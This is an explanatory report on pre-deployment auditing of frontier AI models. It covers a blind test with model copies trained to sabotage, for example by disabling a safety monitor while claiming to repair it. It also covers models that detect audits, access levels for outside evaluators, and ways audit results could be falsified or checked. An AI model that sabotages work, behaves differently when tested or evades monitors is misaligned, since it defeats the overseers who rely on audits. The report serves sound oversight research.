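*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test Anthropic ran of its own audit process in January 2026. The researchers trained three copies of an internal version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or by disabling a safety monitor while claiming to repair it. Two other models were harmless. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model, using the same settings as in a real pre-release audit. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in real audits, then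 had two hours to judge which models were saboteurs.

He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for the harmless models. This is the most encouraging result from any of the games, but the task was also the easiest. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, and one wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic.

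On its own, the automated auditor identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two and usually described it correctly in its summary of each conversation. But the overall report and average scores didn't reveal it, because all five models misbehaved in minor ways and a few serious cases barely moved the averages. Averaging a detector's output over a long transcript hides a brief spike for the same reason. Bowman found the serious cases by reading the highest-scoring conversations. Treutlein and colleagues note that the averages would have exposed all three saboteurs if the harmless models had behaved as well as the commercial Claude models.

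Other audits in 2026 looked for problems that nobody had planted. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants at an AI company, and tested whether they would sabotage safety research and whether they could tell these scenarios from real use. Anthropic (2026) ran simulations that summer with models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. It separated cases where a model obeys a harmful request from cases where it acts on a motive of its own. AISI still describes tests for misalignment as "nascent", because they have to establish what a model will do, not just what it can do.

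No one knows the correct answers in these audits, so the games are the only guide to how strong the evidence from a clean result is. Suppose an audit catches a hidden behaviour 22 per cent of the time, the average for AuditBench's hardest group, and never raises a false alarm. An auditor who began 50 per cent sure that a model had such a behaviour would still be 44 per cent sure after finding nothing. At AuditBench's best overall rate of 58 per cent, the auditor would be 30 per cent sure.

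Even those rates may be too optimistic for a model that can detect an audit. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites a comparison in which, 95 per cent of the time, audit conversations from Petri looked less realistic than matched conversations from real use. The paper's remedy is to generate several possible next steps for the auditor and use a copy of the target model to choose the most realistic. This made the audits more realistic for all four models tested. The models' outputs also mentioned suspicion of a test less often, though the models may still have detected the test without mentioning it.

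Researchers can sometimes confirm an audit's finding about a behaviour that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in other languages, and natural language autoencoders helped Anthropic's researchers locate training data that had caused this. The fault was harmless and visible, which made it a much easier case than a hidden goal. The researchers also had access to the model's activations and the data it had learned from.

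## Giving auditors more than an API

An outsider can see a model's activations, weights or training records only if the developer agrees, and people who study audits have disagreed about how much of this access an auditor needs.

### The dispute in 2024

Casper and colleagues argued that querying a model isn't enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so the result depends on their guesses about which ones matter. A developer who knows what the tests contain can also change how the model answers them without fixing the underlying fault. An auditor with access to the weights can use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, which is faster and more reliable than guessing. As far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading private models had so far relied on queries and a little documentation. Some companies wanted auditors to have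 no more access than that. Google, lobbying on a draft of the EU's AI Act in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input-output testing.

Cen and Alur treated black-box access as the minimum and listed its advantages. Auditors can attribute evidence from queries to the system with certainty, whereas other evidence is less conclusive. Queries expose no private code or data. The same test works on models with different designs and still works after the developer changes the training. Auditors can run it before release, and it takes few enough resources to repeat continually.

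Cen and Alur accepted that some audits need more than an API, and proposed deciding how much more by treating the audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption and works out what evidence would overturn it. Suppose that a rule allows a coding model to falsify fewer than 1 report in 1,000, and an auditor finds no falsehoods in 300 reports. If the rule presumes that the model complies, the model passes, even though a model that broke the rule by falsifying exactly 1 in 1,000 would produce 300 clean reports about 74 per cent of the time (0.999³⁰⁰). If the rule presumes that the model doesn't comply, the developer needs about 3,000 clean reports or some other kind of evidence, which gives it a reason to offer deeper access.

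Later findings have complicated both positions. Models that recognise tests weaken the first advantage on Cen and Alur's list, because they may behave differently in ordinary use than when an auditor queries them. The blind audits gave only mixed support to white-box tools, but they supported Casper and colleagues' case for access to training data, which exposed behaviours that questioning had missed. Since Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting outside evaluators in autumn 2026, people have argued more about the terms of deeper access than about whether to grant it.

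### Why developers hold back

Developers worry about theft because every extra person or machine that can reach the weights gives a thief another way in, and stolen weights run without the developer's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues write that at least two leading companies have already had AI research secrets stolen. This is a good reason not to give auditors a copy of the weights, but they can do a lot without one.

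Secrecy is harder to get around. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. An auditor who works for several developers could also carry ideas from one to another, and privacy law or export controls may limit who can see certain material. For an audit of a model's goals, the sensitive training details may be the most useful evidence. A confidentiality agreement can let the auditor see them, but the public then has to trust the auditor's conclusions without seeing that evidence.

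Audits also require money and staff time. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for a basic audit and several million dollars a year for the most thorough kinds. Speed may matter more than money, because a newer model can be released before an audit lasting several months is finished. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, 2025) cite an interval of roughly 110 days between major model releases. They consider auditors who work inside the company and report to its board. Such auditors reduce the security risk, but outsiders have more reason to doubt their independence.

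### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit can tell how much to rely on it.

| Level | What the auditor gets | Example of what the auditor could assert | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks of API access to several versions, with written reasoning, logits and the option to turn filters off; some internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to draw out; anything the company hides |
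| AAL-2, moderate | Months of grey-box access; samples of training logs and data; incident records; staff interviews | The company's own test results hold up, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Years of white-box access to every model; all training data; authority to examine anything | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
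| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several independent teams, with tamper-evident logs, hardware tests and surprise inspections | The company kept to agreed limits even if it tried to evade them | Entirely new ways of cheating |

They recommend AAL-1 for every frontier developer and, soon, AAL-2 for the most advanced ones. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026. They thought that with heavy investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

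The levels mainly measure how much the auditor has to rely on the company's honesty. A finding about a model's goals also depends on whether the auditor's methods work, and better access to the company doesn't improve them. Even at AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues expect unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques to remain. An AAL-4 team could establish that nobody had tampered with the coding model's weights or records and still not know whether the model pursues accuracy or its reviewer's approval.

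### Arrangements between an API and a copy of the weights

In the simplest arrangement, the auditor sends the developer a set of transcripts and specifies a summary to compute, such as the highest value of one feature in each transcript. The developer runs the transcripts through the model, computes the summary and returns the numbers. The auditor has to trust that the developer used the right model, ran every transcript and reported the true results. The developer also sees the transcripts and may guess from them what the auditor suspects.

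A developer can instead run code that the auditor has written, such as a program that trains a probe or disables components of the model. The developer checks that the program won't copy the weights, runs it where they are stored and reviews the output before releasing it. This is one way to provide what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access. The developer can no longer pick a flattering average, because the auditor has written the analysis. But the developer still chooses which model the program analyses, and can withhold results during the review. The auditor should therefore ask for a log of every run, with a reason for each result that the developer held back.

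With secure hardware, the developer and the auditor need to trust each other less. Some chips have an enclave, a protected area that even the machine's owner can't read. The developer sends in encrypted weights, and the auditor sends in encrypted tests. The chip runs a program that both have approved and releases only the agreed results, along with a signed statement of which program and files it used. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and AISI have tried this on Nvidia chips with software from OpenMined, but only on small systems that weren't in production. If the hardware is sound, the developer can't alter the results, but it could still load weights that differ from the ones its customers use. An auditor who agreed to receive only averages also can't examine the individual results.

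To fine-tune a model, the auditor uploads examples, the developer screens them and trains a copy of the model on them, and the auditor questions the copy. The developer could reject the most revealing examples, train for less time than the auditor asked, or mix in examples of good behaviour. To check that the training happened, the auditor can include a harmless marker in the examples, such as a nonsense question with a fixed answer. If the copy never gives that answer, the training probably didn't happen as described. If it does, some training took place, but the auditor still can't tell which version of the model the developer started from.

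The auditor may also inspect training data and records, which can include test logs, incident reports and minutes of release decisions. The developer could leave out a file or a whole training run. To make such omissions harder, the auditor can draw a random sample from a full index instead of accepting the developer's selection, compare private documents with public ones and interview staff. Brundage and colleagues also suggest protected channels and rewards for whistleblowers, and compute accounting, which checks the computing power a company used against the training it declared.

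A rough calculation shows what compute accounting could catch. By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes

C ≈ 6ND

operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and a second, secret run of that size would be hard to hide. But the Apollo Research and OpenAI team that changed models' beliefs about their graders used only about 20 million tokens per copy. On this model, that would take 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or one part in 500,000 of the original training. Compute accounting could expose a secret model, but it would probably miss the small amount of extra training needed to plant a behaviour. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to catch fairly small hidden runs only at AAL-4.

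### Checking a summary that the developer made

An auditor who receives only summaries can still test whether they are genuine. One easy check is to include the same transcript twice in the list, far apart and under different names. The two results should match, apart from small rounding differences. This catches careless work and crudely invented results, but not a developer who computes the true numbers and then changes a few.

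To catch altered numbers, the auditor can ask the developer to save the full token-by-token record and send a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that would change if anyone edited the file. The auditor picks transcripts at random only after receiving the hash, and the developer then reruns them in an enclave or while someone from the audit team watches.

The number of reruns an auditor needs depends on how many results a dishonest developer would have to change. If the audit covers 2,000 transcripts and the developer altered 100 of them, rerunning 60 gives about a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one. If the developer altered only the ten that mattered, 60 reruns give a 26 per cent chance, and the auditor would need about 520 for a 95 per cent chance. A hidden goal is therefore easiest to edit out without being caught when it shows up in very few transcripts.

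Brundage and colleagues think that if a developer refuses these checks without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as the standards for financial auditors provide.

### Checking that the audited model is the one in use

At AAL-2, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to develop statistical "signatures" of models. The auditor could send the same prompts to the audited copy and, through ordinary customer accounts that the company can't recognise as the auditor's, to the public service, then compare the answers. If both versions provide output probabilities, a few prompts may be enough to tell whether they match. With text alone, the auditor needs far more answers, but can pool evidence from many prompts.

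A signature can reveal that the company has substituted a smaller model or retrained the old one. It is much less useful for detecting a version that behaves differently only when a rare trigger appears, because the two versions give the same answers to nearly every prompt. A hash of the weights would distinguish them, but the auditor would also need proof that the machines serving customers are running the hashed weights. That proof requires hardware checks like those at AAL-4.

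Even with identical weights, an auditor needs the settings in use, because companies also change the system prompt, the filters, the tools a model can use and the rules that determine which of several models answers a request. Brundage and colleagues suggest that each certificate should list the settings it covers and stop being valid when they change materially.

They also warn that an auditor can assess one model correctly and still draw the wrong conclusions about the company. Besides its main product, a developer may have research models, partner previews and versions for particular customers, and its staff may use tools with wider permissions than the public gets.

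### What outside evaluators received in late 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". According to the passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), the team would verify that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of the company's training processes as well as its finished models.

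Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving this access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and office space. That makes access easier but could let the company see what they examine.

METR's publications from the following weeks show how much the terms can vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, under terms that predated the new access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

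METR's evaluators saw extensive non-public data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. They could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to state whether its findings depended on them.

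Deeper access let the evaluators learn more, but readers had to take more on trust. The deep access was also for the question about research speed, while the review of misalignment, the subject closest to a model's goals, relied on a document the company had written. Even with the extra data, the evaluators faced a problem familiar from brain imaging, where the same data can fit several explanations. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain.

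Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff, isn't independent enough and has only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify it.

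However, METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is some evidence of independent judgement, but it doesn't answer the objection that Anthropic can end the arrangement.

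OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors are also voluntary. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents them as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, companies pledged in that accord to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. A company can do so without giving any of them the access an employee has.

### What the rules require

The European Union's rules go further than California's. The AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model itself and to request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. This power extends only to the Commission and the experts it appoints, not to other auditors. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice also agree to use qualified outside evaluators for models that pose systemic risks. The code makes exceptions, for instance if the model is similar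 to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

The code sets weaker requirements for the company's own controls. Gomez and colleagues explain that each signatory must make its board or an equivalent body responsible for assurance that its risk management is adequate. The code doesn't specify who does the checking, so a company can use its own staff.

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require them to give any outside evaluator access. New York City is stricter about hiring software. As Cen and Alur describe, its Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit before first use and every year afterwards, with a public summary. Auditors can do what that law requires, which is to check whether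 a tool selects some groups less often than others, by examining the tool's outputs, but they can't determine a model's goals that way.

International promises are looser still. In the Paris Call, formally the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), developers promise to support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". This support should also be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a developer that gives outsiders only an API could argue that it already complies. The Dutch government lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. The companies include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft but not Google or Meta. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak.

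In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed in November that the United States put such access into law. His outline has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. A legal requirement could remove the weakness that Gyges identified, since a company could no longer dismiss its evaluators at will. Amodei's September essay had compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, and banks can't dismiss those supervisors. But *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for the proposals outside Anthropic. For now, the evaluators inside American AI companies work under contracts with the companies they evaluate.
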